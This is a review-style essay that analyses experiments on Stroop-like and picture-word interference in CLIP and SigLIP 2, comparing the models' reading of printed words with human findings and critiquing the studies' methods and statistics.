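| "The color of the background is ..." | 59.63 | 1.69 | 38.63 | 0.05 |
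| colour name alone | 77.07 | 1.07 | 21.78 | 0.09 |
| "The text says ..." | 85.16 | 0.81 | 13.95 | 0.08 |

Arias and colleagues used the first caption for the rest of their tests because it produced the most ink answers. They think CLIP understands it better than the 2021 caption, but the difference is less than half a percentage point, and both captions score far below the 9 per cent expected from random guessing among eleven colours. CLIP is not guessing at random, however, since fewer than one answer in a thousand named a colour that was missing from the image.

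The captions did have some effect, since word answers fell from 85 per cent with captions about what the text says to 60 per cent with captions about the font. But background answers rose by 24 points and ink answers by less than 2. Captions about the font and captions about the background gave nearly identical results, with 38.0 and 38.6 per cent background answers. So CLIP gives more weight to colour when the caption is about colour, but it does not find the colour of the letters. In the shape images, by contrast, it could tell an object from its background.

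The last row of the table is a reading task, because the correct answer is the word. CLIP got 85 per cent right and gave the ink colour less than 1 per cent of the time. In the first row, where the correct answer was the ink colour, it gave the word 60 per cent of the time. This is a large asymmetry in the same direction as in Stroop's experiments, though Arias and colleagues do not present it that way. In the reading task, however, CLIP also gave the background colour 14 per cent of the time. Colour can evidently disturb CLIP's reading if it covers enough of the image, which fits the view of Melara and Algom that the direction of interference depends on how easy each feature is to pick out.

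White backgrounds remove the competing colour and bring the test closer to Stroop's sheets. With them, CLIP named the ink in 16.7 per cent of the images, the word in 81.1 per cent and neither in 2.2 per cent. Compared with white backgrounds, coloured ones reduced ink answers by about six sevenths but word answers by only about a quarter.

The results also vary between colours. Each of the ten inks makes up a tenth of the white-background images, so the accuracy for each ink can be calculated from the paper's breakdown. It is about 26 per cent for green, 25 for purple and 24 for blue, but only about 10 for black, grey and brown. The low figures for black and grey match the shape tests. However, the word BLACK determined the answer in about 82 per cent of the images that contained it, so CLIP readily gives the label "black" when it can read the word. For GREY, the figure was only about half.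 On coloured backgrounds, it was about 19 per cent for WHITE and 88 for PURPLE. The word's influence is strong on average but varies widely, so a test with only a few colours could easily overestimate or underestimate it.

### Is CLIP unable to avoid reading?

Arias and colleagues describe the white-background result as a strong Stroop effect that leaves CLIP "unable to avoid reading". This amounts to claiming that CLIP reads automatically. In people, the evidence for automatic reading is that they try to ignore the word and fail.

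CLIP cannot try to ignore the word. Its image encoder has no access to the captions, so the embedding of RED in blue ink is the same for all five captions in the table. The captions can favour one part of the embedding over another, but they cannot change how the encoder processes the word. CLIP's design therefore makes it read the word regardless of the question, and this would be true even if the word never affected an answer. In the experiments, the word also dominated the comparison for every caption tested.

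In Cohen and colleagues' network, by contrast, the instruction acts on the ink pathway itself. Without an instruction, that network answers with the word. CLIP's behaviour on white backgrounds is closer to this than to that of a person doing Stroop's task.

The form of the answer might also matter. Goh and Arias gave CLIP only text to choose from, and Stroop's students likewise always answered in words. When Durgin's participants pointed to colour patches instead, the word hardly disturbed them. A comparable test for CLIP, which neither Goh nor Arias ran, would match the image of the coloured word with images of plain colour patches instead of captions.

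### Neurons for words and neurons for colours

Arias and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the image encoder. The version of CLIP they describe has a convolutional encoder. The neurons in each layer respond to patches of the image, and deeper layers respond to more complex patterns.

Arias and colleagues first measured how much each neuron in CLIP depends on colour. They found the 100 ImageNet patches that excited the neuron most, turned them grey and measured how much its response changed. A small change means that the neuron responds mainly to shape. CLIP had a slightly lower proportion of colour-selective neurons than is usual in networks trained only to recognise objects. Its colour-selective neurons favoured the hues that are common in ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.965. Arias and colleagues suspect that learning to read turned some colour neurons into pattern neurons, but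 they did not compare CLIP with the same network before it learned to read, so this remains a guess.

For the Stroop images they devised a second measure, the color-label selectivity index. Take the $N$ image patches that excite a neuron most, with activations $w_1, \dots, w_N$. For a colour label $c$, the index is

$$f_c = \frac{\sum_{j \in c} w_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} w_l},$$

where the upper sum runs only over the patches that contain the label. Suppose a neuron's four best patches have activations of 10, 8, 6 and 6, and the word RED appears in the first three. Its index for the word RED is 24/30, or 0.8. If the inks in those patches were all different, its index for any one ink would be much lower, and the neuron would count as selective for the word.

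Using this index, along with each neuron's responses to ImageNet, they sorted the neurons into five types.

| Type | What excites the neuron |
|---|---|
| Colour | one colour, as ink or background |
| Any word | any written word, whatever its colour or meaning |
| Colour word | one colour name, in any ink |
| Multimodal colour | one colour as ink, as background and as a written name |
| Not activated | Stroop images excite it less than half as much as ImageNet images do |

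The early layers contained many neurons for achromatic colours and many for chromatic colours. Arias and colleagues associate the achromatic ones with basic shapes and the fine detail of the lettering. Colour-word neurons became more common in the deeper layers, as expected if the network assembles letters into words step by step. Multimodal colour neurons unexpectedly appeared in the shallower layers, whereas earlier work had found multimodal neurons deep in the network. Arias and colleagues attribute the difference to colour being a simple property. The yellow neuron that Goh and colleagues reported in 2021 does not contradict this, because they examined only the last convolutional layer.

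The layers nearest the output have many word neurons, which is consistent with CLIP naming the written word instead of the ink colour. But the number of neurons does not measure their influence, since a few colour neurons with strong connections to the embedding could outweigh many word neurons with weak ones. The sorting of neurons also depends on what counts as a "high" index, and the definitions give no cut-off. Establishing the cause requires ablation, which means switching off part of the network and testing it again. Researchers later did this with components through which CLIP reads text.

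### The missing neutral word

All the word images in the 2024 study are incongruent. Stroop compared his words with coloured squares, but Arias and colleagues did not include coloured text without a competing colour name, such as TABLE in blue letters or a row of blue Xs. The 16.7 per cent therefore has two possible explanations. CLIP may be able to name the colour of letters but fail when they spell another colour, which would be interference. Or it may be poor at naming the colour of any text, perhaps because letters are thin and cover little of the image, and may answer with the written word because it cannot identify the colour.

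The shape tests are the closest equivalent to Stroop's squares. On achromatic backgrounds, CLIP correctly named the colour of a chromatic shape in 92.9 per cent of cases and of an achromatic one in 73.7 per cent. Weighting these for the ten inks of the white-background test gives about 89 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent for words. The difference of about 72 percentage points is probably an overestimate of the interference, because a filled circle shows much more colour than a word does, the caption was different, and the backgrounds included black and grey as well as white.

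The kind of error CLIP makes is better evidence that the word has an effect of its own. A model that merely had trouble identifying the ink colour would spread its mistakes over the other colours on the list. On white backgrounds, CLIP answered with the written word 81.1 per cent of the time and with any other wrong colour only 2.2 per cent of the time. The word therefore determines the wrong answers, but only a neutral item can show whether CLIP would have answered correctly without it.

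Later tests support the original observation and mostly support interpreting it as interference. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, found that a CLIP model with a different type of image encoder named the ink colour of incongruent words only 20 per cent of the time, while SigLIP 2, a newer contrastive model, did so about 6 per cent of the time. When they replaced the colour words with scrambled nonwords, CLIP named the ink colour in about 78 per cent of cases. CLIP can therefore usually name the colour of letters, and most of its failure on colour words comes from what the letters spell.

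## Words printed over photographs: does their meaning matter to CLIP?

The human task closest to CLIP's mistake with the apple labeled "iPod" is picture-word interference, in which people name a picture that has a word printed on it. People respond differently depending on whether the word on a picture of a horse, for example, names another animal, something associated with horses, or something unrelated. If CLIP does too, its image encoder may link the written word with the pictured object. If every word interferes equally regardless of the picture, CLIP's errors resemble human interference only superficially.

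### How related words slow people down

Words slow picture naming more than rows of Xs do, and real words slow it more than made-up ones. People name a picture fastest when the word is its name, according to *An Information-Theoretic Account of Semantic Interference in Word Production*. A word from the same category as the object, such as APPLE on a banana, slows them more than an unrelated word does, which psychologists call the semantic interference effect. A word associated with the object but from a different category tends to speed up naming.

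Rosinski reported the effect in 1977 from the time people took to name whole lists of pictures. Lupker (1979), in *The semantic nature of response competition in the picture-word interference task*, timed each picture separately. People were about 30 milliseconds slower when the word came from the same category as the picture than when it was unrelated. Bürki, Elbuy and colleagues (2020), in *Picture naming in the context of semantically related distractors*, put the standard error of that difference at about 15 milliseconds, so Lupker's estimate was rough.

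They then pooled 162 sets of results in which the word and the picture appeared at nearly the same time. Related words slowed naming by an average of 21 milliseconds compared with unrelated words. The 95 per cent credible interval was 18 to 24 milliseconds, meaning that the true average has a 95 per cent probability of lying in that range, given their data and model. With unrelated words, people took between 570 and 1,344 milliseconds to name a picture, depending on the study, so a related word added only about 2 to 4 per cent. Most of the studies for which Bürki and colleagues had raw data were too small to detect an effect of this size reliably.

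The effect depends heavily on timing. It was about 25 milliseconds when word and picture appeared together, 18 when the word came slightly earlier and 11 when it came slightly later. With a gap of 200 milliseconds or more, it was close to zero. The effect also depends on repetition. In Miozzo and Caramazza (2003), it fell from 69 milliseconds the first time people saw a particular picture with a particular word to about 20 by the fourth. *What did we learn from forty years of research on semantic interference*, the journal version of the meta-analysis, identifies only timing and repetition as factors that change the effect.

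The evidence is mixed on whether words closer in meaning to a picture interfere more with naming it. Vigliocco and colleagues (2004) found that interference decreased as the relation weakened. Mahon and colleagues (2007) found the reverse. The word WHALE slowed people naming a horse, but ZEBRA did not. Hutson and Damian (2014), in *Semantic gradients in picture-word interference tasks*, repeated two experiments that had given opposite answers. They found semantic interference in both, largely regardless of how strongly word and picture were related. Several measures of this relation did not predict the interference for individual pictures either.

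### Two accounts of the delay

Psychologists disagree about the stage at which the related word causes the delay. According to the lexical-selection account, a picture of a horse activates the concept of a horse and, more weakly, related concepts such as zebra, and each concept activates its word. If ZEBRA is printed on the picture, the word "zebra" receives activation from both the picture and the print, so it competes more strongly with "horse".

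According to the response-exclusion account, the delay comes later. People are ready to say the printed word before they are ready to name the picture, and they must discard the word before they can answer. This takes longer if the word is a plausible answer, such as the name of another animal when the picture shows an animal. Lupker found that words people could easily picture interfered more, and concluded that any model of the task must include the word's "relevance" to naming the picture.

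The two accounts make different predictions for tasks in which people prepare an answer and wait for a signal before saying it. Competition between words should no longer slow people down at that point, because they have already chosen their word. Janssen and colleagues (2008) found interference in such a task, which favoured the response-exclusion account, but later attempts found it only when people answered immediately. Bürki and colleagues conclude that the two accounts make the same predictions for most variables.

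In most of these accounts, the written word DOG and a picture of a dog activate the same representation of meaning. Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues tested whether this is true of CLIP.

### 41,100 photographs with words on them

*Language-biased image classification* used 274 photographs from two collections made for brain-imaging research. The study printed each of 150 words on each photograph, which gave 41,100 images. Twelve of the words named broad categories, such as ANIMAL, and 138 named specific ones, such as DOG. The words were red with a white border, in the centre of the image, and small enough to leave most of the object visible.

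CLIP then labelled each image using captions that began "a photo of a ..." and ended with either one of the 12 broad words or one of the 138 specific ones. Lemesle and colleagues counted a label as switched if it differed from the one CLIP gave the same photograph without a word. They also counted how many switched labels fitted the printed word. A label fitted if it was the word itself or, when one was broad and the other specific, a label such as "animal" for the word DOG.

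| Word on the photograph | Labels available | Labels switched (%) | Switched labels that fit the word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| broad | 12 broad | 92.77 | 99.28 |
| specific | 138 specific | 73.97 | 93.49 |
| broad | 138 specific | 41.24 | 45.70 |
| specific | 12 broad | 28.29 | 36.30 |

These figures come from a version of CLIP with a transformer as its image encoder. Five other versions gave the same pattern.

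The printed word had much more influence on CLIP when it was also one of the available labels. People show a milder form of this in the Stroop task, where colour words interfere most if they are also possible answers. But the word still had some influence on CLIP when it was not on the list. When the photograph had a broad word printed on it and the labels were specific, 45.7 per cent of the labels CLIP switched to fitted the word. If the new labels were unrelated to the word, only about one in twelve would fit it, assuming that each specific label belongs to one broad category. So when printing ANIMAL on a photograph changes CLIP's label, the new label is often the name of an animal.

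This is evidence that the word's meaning affects the label, but it does not show that the effect arises in the image encoder. The image encoder might represent only which letters are present. The text encoder, which learned from captions that dogs are animals, could then provide the link between the word and the label when CLIP compares the image with its labels. Lemesle and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

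Some of the switching may not depend on meaning. In a further test, the word ANIMAL switched 57.66 per cent of labels, while the made-up words ATIPOL and ALIPIL switched 26.64 and 28.46 per cent and the random string MZWXNMSCZP switched 18.25 per cent. Real words also slow people more than made-up ones do. But ANIMAL, unlike the made-up words, has a matching label, so the difference may reflect the list of labels more than the meaning of the word. (The same caveat applies to the scrambled nonwords that left CLIP able to name most ink colours in the 2026 test.) If this test used the broad labels, as the choice of ANIMAL suggests, it is fairer to compare the made-up words with specific words such as DOG, which also have no label of their own. These specific words switched 28.29 per cent of labels, about as many as the made-up words.

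Before the word was added, CLIP gave a lower probability to the labels that later switched than to those that did not, especially when the word was not one of the available labels. So when two labels have nearly equal scores, any lettering across the middle of a photograph may be enough to change the label.

### Mentioning the printed word in the caption

The caption "a photo of a dog" could also describe a photograph of the word DOG, so Lemesle and colleagues tried captions that specified whether the label referred to the picture or to the word. The table gives the percentage of labels switched, where X is the label and Y is the word on the photograph.

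| Caption | Broad word, broad labels | Specific word, specific labels | Broad word, specific labels | Specific word, broad labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a X" | 92.77 | 73.97 | 41.24 | 28.29 |
| *Label refers to the picture* | | | | |
| "a red word label over a picture of a X" | 87.69 | 66.23 | 44.16 | 29.64 |
| "a word is printed in a red font over ... a X" | 91.34 | 69.72 | 44.86 | 35.29 |
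| "a photo of a word written in a red font over ... a X" | 86.53 | 62.69 | 43.07 | 30.78 |
| *Label refers to the word* | | | | |
| "a text that says X" | 96.78 | 88.22 | 52.50 | 54.58 |
| "a word of a X is printed in a red font ..." | 95.48 | 78.02 | 51.65 | 46.28 |
| "a photo of the word X written in a red font ..." | 96.22 | 85.05 | 53.58 | 42.91 |
| *Caption also names the printed word* | | | | |
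| "a photo of the word Y ... over a picture of a X" | 34.34 | 34.92 | 35.33 | 31.04 |

When the caption is about the word, a switched label is usually correct, so the high rates in those rows show that CLIP can read. Captions about the picture helped very little, lowering the rate by 1 to 11 points when the word was among the labels and raising it slightly when it was not. As with the ink colours, the wording shifted CLIP's answers somewhat but did not make it ignore the word.

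Naming the printed word in the caption worked much better. If the word on the photograph is ELECTRIC, every candidate caption mentions "electric" and only the label for the picture differs. The match between the printed word and the caption adds roughly the same amount to every similarity. Adding the same amount to every similarity does not change CLIP's probabilities, which depend only on the differences between similarities.

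This removes most of the word's advantage, but the word still affects CLIP's labels. About a third of the labels still switched in all four conditions, somewhat more than with the nonsense strings. Some of those switches may come from the presence of lettering, whatever it spells. The user also has to know in advance which word is on the photograph.

### The test for related words

Lemesle and colleagues used Word2Vec to test whether related words had more influence. Word2Vec gives each word a vector based on the words that tend to appear near it in text. For each image, they measured the cosine similarity between the printed word and the label CLIP had given the bare photograph. If CLIP behaved like people, these pairs should have been more similar for switched images than for unswitched ones. The similarity scores had similar distributions for both groups in all four conditions, and changing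 the captions or the version of CLIP made no difference. Comparing spelling instead of meaning gave the same result.

Lemesle and colleagues conclude that interference in CLIP, unlike in people, does not depend on how the word and picture are related in meaning. Three weaknesses in their test make this conclusion less certain.

The most important caveat is that Word2Vec similarity might not predict interference in people either. Word2Vec gives high similarity scores to words that often occur together, so it may rate "horse" and "saddle" as close even though they belong to different categories. In people, such associated words tend to speed up naming, while words from the same category slow it down, so a single similarity score mixes opposite effects. Hutson and Damian also failed to predict people's interference from measures of this kind, so the lack of a relationship in CLIP is not clearly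 a difference from people.

The second weakness is that a label either switches or does not, whereas human response times vary continuously. Fuhrmeister and Bürki (2021), in *Distributional properties of semantic interference in picture naming*, found that the semantic effect is present in people's fastest responses and grows in their slower ones. A switching rate does not capture such differences in size. Suppose a photograph of a horse with no printed word has a similarity of 0.28 with the caption for "horse", 0.24 with "zebra" and 0.16 with "chair", and that printing a word adds 0.14 to the similarity with that word's caption. Printing ZEBRA raises the similarity with "zebra" to 0.38, and printing CHAIR raises the similarity with "chair" to 0.30. Both labels switch, so they count equally, although "zebra" beats "horse" by 0.10 and "chair" beats it by only 0.02. With broad words and broad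 labels, more than nine labels in ten switched, which left little room for related words to switch more labels than unrelated ones.

A positive result here would not have settled the question either. ZEBRA has the advantage only because a horse looks like a zebra, which requires no link between the written word and the picture. A useful test would print a word from the same category, an associated word and an unrelated word on separate copies of the same photograph. It would then measure how much each word changed the photograph's similarity to each label, which would subtract the picture's own resemblance to the labels.

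The third weakness is that only the condition with specific words and specific labels corresponds directly to the 21-millisecond effect in the human experiments. That average comes only from people naming specific objects in the presence of other specific words. In a conference abstract on picture-word interference, Costa, Mahon and colleagues describe related words as having contrasting effects when people name an object's category and when they name the object itself.

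CLIP compares captions with an image instead of producing a name, so its task is also closer to matching a written word to one of several pictures. *Different Loci of Semantic Interference in Picture Naming vs. Word-Picture Matching Tasks* notes that researchers usually attribute interference in the matching task to how people process meaning, and interference in naming to how they choose a word. An explanation in which people must clear a prepared word before speaking cannot apply to CLIP, even if it is correct for people.

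### Comparing images with one another

Lemesle and colleagues also looked inside the image encoder using representational similarity analysis, a method neuroscientists use to compare brains with models. The network produces a vector for each image in a set. For every pair of images $i$ and $j$, the analyst calculates a dissimilarity $d_{ij}$, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. These values fill a square table with one row and one column per image. If the images are ordered by category and the network gives similar vectors to images in the same category, squares of low values appear along the diagonal. The table describes only how the images relate to one another, so it can be compared across systems whose internal units have nothing in common.

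The researchers used the 156 photographs from one of the two collections, which fall into five categories (faces, bodies, animals, objects and scenes). These categories appeared as squares in CLIP's table and in the tables of two networks trained to recognise objects without any language. The researchers then recalculated CLIP's table with ANIMAL printed on every photograph, and again with PERSON. Both words made the photographs more alike overall but left the category squares in place, and the ANIMAL and PERSON tables looked similar. The researchers argue that if CLIP represented the word ANIMAL in the same way as pictures of animals, the word should have affected some categories more than others.

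The similarity between the ANIMAL and PERSON tables is weak evidence, because the same word was on every photograph in each table. Suppose a word simply adds the same vector $w$ to every image's embedding. Let the image embeddings have length 1 and let $w$ be at right angles to all of them. The new dissimilarity is then

$$d'_{ij} = \frac{d_{ij}}{1 + \|w\|^2}.$$

If $w$ also has length 1, every value in the table halves. The squares remain and the values are lower throughout, much as Lemesle and colleagues found, and any other word with a vector of that length would produce the same table. If the vector for ANIMAL instead leans slightly towards animal pictures, with a dot product of 0.05 with each of them, a dissimilarity of 0.40 between two animal pictures falls to 0.19 instead of 0.20, a difference too small to notice when comparing the tables by eye.

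A second comparison in the paper's appendix, between photographs with and without words, is better suited to the question. If CLIP represented the written word ANIMAL the same way as a pictured animal, every photograph with that word should have moved closer to the plain photographs of animals in particular. No such shift is visible. But with the same assumed lean of 0.05, the expected shift is only about 0.035, which is hard to see in such a table. A difference of that size between captions is still large enough to change which label CLIP picks.

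In 2021, Goh and colleagues found a neuron in CLIP that responds both to the colour yellow and to images of the word "yellow". This can be consistent with the conclusion that CLIP's word and picture representations are separate. The embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so a few units that respond to both a thing and its name would hardly change the overall similarity between images. Such a unit also does not by itself make the thing and its name interchangeable for the rest of the network. A more cautious conclusion is that any overlap between the two representations is too small to dominate the embedding.

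The way models learn to read also suggests that the overlap is limited. In *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) found that models become able to read text in images abruptly, after much training, whereas they learn to recognise the content of images gradually from the start. They learn to match images with rendered text (text presented as an image) more slowly still. A model can therefore read a word long before it reliably connects an image of that word with a photograph of what it names.

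### Spelling against meaning

Words that differ in meaning usually also differ in spelling, so an image encoder could tell DOG from CAR by letter shapes alone. Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, built a set of word pairs to separate meaning from spelling. Some pairs are synonyms that look different, such as SOFA and COUCH, and others are look-alikes with different meanings, such as HORSE and HOUSE. An encoder that represents meaning should place the synonyms close together and the look-alikes apart, while one that represents only letter shapes should do the opposite.

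Wang and Ma measured the intrinsic dimension of the network's representations of these words at each layer. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions needed to describe how a set of points varies. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to specify any point on it. A falling intrinsic dimension means the network is compressing its representation.

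In the early layers, spelling and meaning competed. In the later layers, the intrinsic dimension fell and the network distinguished meanings more accurately, but mostly because it got better at distinguishing spellings. A clear separation by meaning emerged only in the final block, the last group of layers before the output. Wang and Ma conclude that words are visual texture in most of the network, and they reject the common assumption that understanding of meaning builds steadily across layers. *Dyslexify* (2025) also places the parts of CLIP that carry information about written words in the latter half of its layers.

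This supports Lemesle and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP handles written words differently from the things they name, at least through most of the image encoder. But they analysed the output, which comes after the final block, where Wang and Ma do find meaning. That fits with ANIMAL leading CLIP to choose animal names, and makes it less likely that the text encoder supplies the whole link between the word and those names.

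The two studies also test different things. A test with synonyms can show whether the encoder places SOFA near COUCH, but not whether it places SOFA near a photograph of a sofa. An encoder could group written words by meaning in one region of its embedding space and photographs by content in another. Lemesle and colleagues would then find no shared representation, even though the encoder had encoded the word's meaning.

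Wang and Ma also found that continuing to train only the final block made the model more resistant to typographic attacks, because it became better at distinguishing meaningful words from meaningless text patterns. So better reading does not necessarily lead to more interference, which was also true of older schoolchildren in the Stroop task.

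## Why the written word outweighs the ink in CLIP and SigLIP 2

Teker and colleagues tested CLIP and SigLIP 2 on both the word and the ink color in the same images, which is necessary to measure an asymmetry between the two attributes. They then searched CLIP's image embeddings for the reason the word outweighs the ink.

Each test image showed one of ten colour names in one of ten inks on a white background, for 10 congruent and 90 incongruent images. One list of ten captions named the word ("The text says RED") and another named the ink ("The text is written in red color"). In each list, the caption most similar to the image counted as the model's answer.

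| Model | Word named, incongruent | Ink named, incongruent | Word and ink named, congruent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.8% (88 of 90) | 20.0% (18 of 90) | 100% |
| SigLIP 2 | 100% (90 of 90) | 5.6% (5 of 90) | 100% |

The ink almost never interfered with either model's reading, but the word caused most attempts to name the ink to fail. This asymmetry is in the same direction as Stroop's, but it appears in errors, which his students rarely left uncorrected. CLIP named the ink correctly 18 times out of 90, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 29 per cent, which is consistent with the 16.7 per cent that Arias and colleagues found on white backgrounds. Teker and colleagues also generated 23,338 images with varied background textures, tones, brightness and positions, all but ten of them incongruent. On these images, CLIP read 99.5 per cent of the words correctly and named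 15.9 per cent of the inks correctly.

The perfect scores on congruent images can't serve as a baseline, because a model that only read the words would also score 100 per cent. There are only ten such images, and a model with a true accuracy of 74 per cent would get all ten right about one time in twenty. Two of the team's further tests come closer to the neutral images the comparison needs.

### Fading the letters and scrambling them

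Teker and colleagues varied the letters' size, weight and contrast with the background. Their size percentages cover all 100 images, and the word and ink columns add up to 110, evidently because the ten congruent images count in both. The table leaves out those ten images.

| Change to the image | CLIP names the word (of 90) | CLIP names the ink (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| 48-point letters | 87 | 3 |
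| 72-point letters | 85 | 5 |
| 90-point letters | 79 | 11 |
| 108-point letters | 67 | 23 |
| high contrast | 79 | 11 |
| medium contrast | 75 | 15 |
| low contrast | 61 | 29 |
| letters the same as the background | 0 | 90 |

With 90-point text, CLIP named 11 inks in this test and 18 in the main test, which used the same size. The gap may be due to the captions, which began "The word is written in" in this test instead of "The text is written in".

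The team's summary is that CLIP reads when it can. They attribute the extra ink answers at 108 points to letters running off the edge of the image, which makes the word harder to read. But larger letters also have more coloured area, and ink answers were already rising between 48 and 90 points. A narrow typeface, which has less ink, gave only 3 ink answers. However, bold and light letters both gave 11, so area cannot be the whole explanation.

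In the last row the letters are no longer visible, apparently because the whole image is the ink colour, and CLIP names that colour every time. This is the study's closest match to Stroop's solid squares, although a full field shows far more colour than letters do. Four levels of contrast are also too few to show where reading breaks down. *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026) reports that vision-language models go from misreading single words to reading them over a narrow range of contrast, and that this range varies with the model and letter size.

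Letter size and weight hardly affected SigLIP 2, which named the ink colour on 5 to 7 of the 90 incongruent images throughout. Teker and colleagues call its bias rigid, but the ink caption won in 11 per cent of cases at high contrast and 67 per cent at low contrast, which contradicts this. With the letters invisible, the word caption still won a third of the time and more than half of the cases were ties, which makes little sense if there was nothing to read. All the percentages in the contrast test are multiples of one ninth, so it may have used as few as nine images.

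The other near-neutral test replaced the colour words with scrambled or altered versions, such as GREL and GRIV, in 500 images. CLIP named the ink in 389 of them, or 78 per cent. In another 49, the nonword resembled the name of its own ink colour, so the answer could have come from either the word or the ink. In 28, CLIP answered with the colour that the nonword resembled, for example "green" for GRIV in red. Taking 78 per cent as a baseline, a real colour word lowers CLIP's accuracy by about 58 percentage points, which is interference in the strict sense.

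In a control experiment, the team printed the nonsense word "zarp" in all ten inks and added "zarp" to CLIP's list of colour choices. CLIP chose "zarp" every time. So a meaningless string can completely override the ink colour if one of the captions contains that string. The ink did well in the GRIV test partly because no caption matched the letters exactly.

In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) showed CLIP images of random letter strings and had it pick the matching text from 20,000 candidates. It picked correctly for 62 per cent of the nonsense strings, compared with 76 per cent for real words. CLIP can evidently match spelling to spelling even when a string has no meaning. In the Stroop task, the colour words on the images also appear in the captions, so the ink colour has to compete with an exact spelling match.

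### Distances between words and between colours

The spelling match explains why the word has an advantage, but not why the ink is so weak against it. To study this, Teker and colleagues compared three sets of ten images using representational similarity analysis, the method that Lemesle's group had applied to photographs. One set showed plain colours, another showed colour words in grey, and the third showed coloured words. For each set they tabulated the dissimilarity between every pair of images. They then measured how the table changed when words were added to colours and when colours were added to words:

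$$\Delta_{\text{word}} = R_{\text{word+ink}} - R_{\text{ink}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{ink}} = R_{\text{word+ink}} - R_{\text{word}}.$$

The word produced the larger changes, and they concluded that CLIP represents it more strongly than the ink. But subtracting one expression from the other gives

$$\Delta_{\text{word}} - \Delta_{\text{ink}} = R_{\text{word}} - R_{\text{ink}}.$$

The coloured words cancel out of the comparison between the two maps, so it depends only on the grey words and the plain colours. It contains no information about how word and ink combine in a single image, but it does show that CLIP places the ten colour words further apart from one another than it places the ten colours.

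This is still relevant because Melara and Algom trace part of the human asymmetry to a similar imbalance in discriminability. A fair test of the asymmetry would use words and colours that CLIP separates equally well, such as a few similar-looking words and a few very different colours. Teker's team, however, used the same ten colours throughout.

CLIP also has trouble with colour when an image contains no text. Hsieh, Vasu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalLens*, generated images of four shapes in four colours and used each image to search for others like it. CLIP scored 90 out of 100 for finding images of the same shape and 57 for finding images of the same colour. The score is mean average precision, which is 100 if all the right images come first in the ranking. Some of the ink's disadvantage in the Stroop task therefore comes from how CLIP embeds colour in general.

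### Steering the embedding

A geometric difference need not affect answers. Teker and colleagues therefore edited CLIP's image embeddings directly, which researchers call steering. For each word they averaged the embeddings of the images that contain it, and for each ink the embeddings of the images printed in it. They kept only the dimensions that varied little across those images, on the assumption that these encode the concept. To change RED into BLUE, they subtracted the average for RED and added the average for BLUE:

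$$E' = E - \mu_{\text{RED}} + \mu_{\text{BLUE}}.$$

The edit counted as a success if the new embedding was more similar to the target's caption than to the source's.

| Edit | Success (%) | Average lead of the target caption | Average vector length |
|---|---|---|---|
| change the word | 100 | +0.0934 | 6.36 |
| change the ink | 36.67 | −0.0017 | 2.99 |
| change both | 100 | +0.1172 | not given |

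Word vectors were about twice as long as ink vectors and more distinct from one another. The ink vectors largely pointed the same way, with an average cosine similarity of 0.79. The lengths appear to measure how far an edit moves the embedding, since the appendix lists them by pair, such as 2.09 for changing orange ink to brown and 6.61 for changing the word ORANGE to BROWN. Changing the ink moves CLIP's embedding a short distance, which usually isn't enough to change which caption fits better.

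The imbalance is plausible, but some details of the analysis are inconsistent. The appendix describes the embeddings as scaled to length 1. The difference between two averages of such vectors cannot be longer than 2, so a length of 6.36 is impossible. The lengths probably come from unscaled embeddings, in which case only their ratio of about 2.1 matters. The appendix also describes the vectors as built from congruent images, ten for each concept, whereas the main text describes them as built from all images with a given ink or word. The main text must be right, because the set has only one congruent image per colour, and using congruent images alone would make the vector for red ink identical to the vector for the word RED.

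The table gives the new ink colour's lead after the edit but not before it, so it doesn't show how far the edit moved the image. Suppose an image of red letters starts with a similarity of 0.27 to the "red" caption and 0.24 to the "blue" caption, a lead of −0.03 for blue. An edit that raises this lead to −0.002 closes most of the gap but still counts as a failure. After a failed edit, the image still fits its original ink better than the new one, which suggests that the embedding contains some trace of the ink. Teker and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate how far colour can be steered if CLIP spreads it over many dimensions.

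Other experiments do find colour information in the embedding. *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* reports that changing a word's hue but not its text shifts CLIP-type embeddings, for instance along an axis from pleasant to unpleasant. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested images of two objects in different colours, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube. CLIP picked the right caption over one with the colours swapped 50 to 56 per cent of the time, which is about chance. But a simple classifier fitted to the same image embeddings recovered the colour of a given object in 95 to 99 per cent of unseen images.

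An image embedding can therefore encode an object's colour even when matching the image to captions fails to recover it. Koishigarina and colleagues improved the matching by applying a linear transformation to the text embeddings alone. This suggests another explanation for CLIP's 20 per cent score on ink colour. The embedding of GREEN in red ink may encode the red clearly, but in a direction that the embedding of the caption "written in red color" barely aligns with. A classifier fitted to the embeddings of Stroop images would test this, but Teker and colleagues did not fit one. They also ran their embedding analyses only on CLIP, which leaves SigLIP 2's even lower ink score unexplained.

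### What a question can change when the image is already encoded

The answer depends on both the image and the caption, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the word GREEN appears in red ink, and the image embedding represents the word with strength 2 and the ink colour with strength 1. Each caption has one weight for the written word and another for the visible colour. The "green" caption matches the word, so it scores 2 times the word weight, while the "red" caption matches the ink, so it scores 1 times the colour weight.

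| Weight on word | Weight on colour | Score for "green" | Score for "red" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | green (the word) |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | red (the ink) |

Both kinds of caption give colour more weight than the word, but only the one with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gives it enough for the ink to win. When the weights add up to 1, the ink wins if the word's weight is below one third. The strengths of 2 and 1 are the same in both rows because the image encoder produced them without seeing any caption. The numbers are invented, though the 2-to-1 ratio of strengths is close to the one Teker's team measured between word and ink vectors.

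When the candidates were bare colour names, CLIP's image embedding was closer to the written word on 87 of the 90 incongruent images and closer to the ink colour on 3. With full sentences about the ink, it was closer to the ink colour on 18. The image embeddings were identical in both cases, so the sentences must have made the difference, but they weren't weighted strongly enough towards colour to match the ink on more than a fifth of the images.

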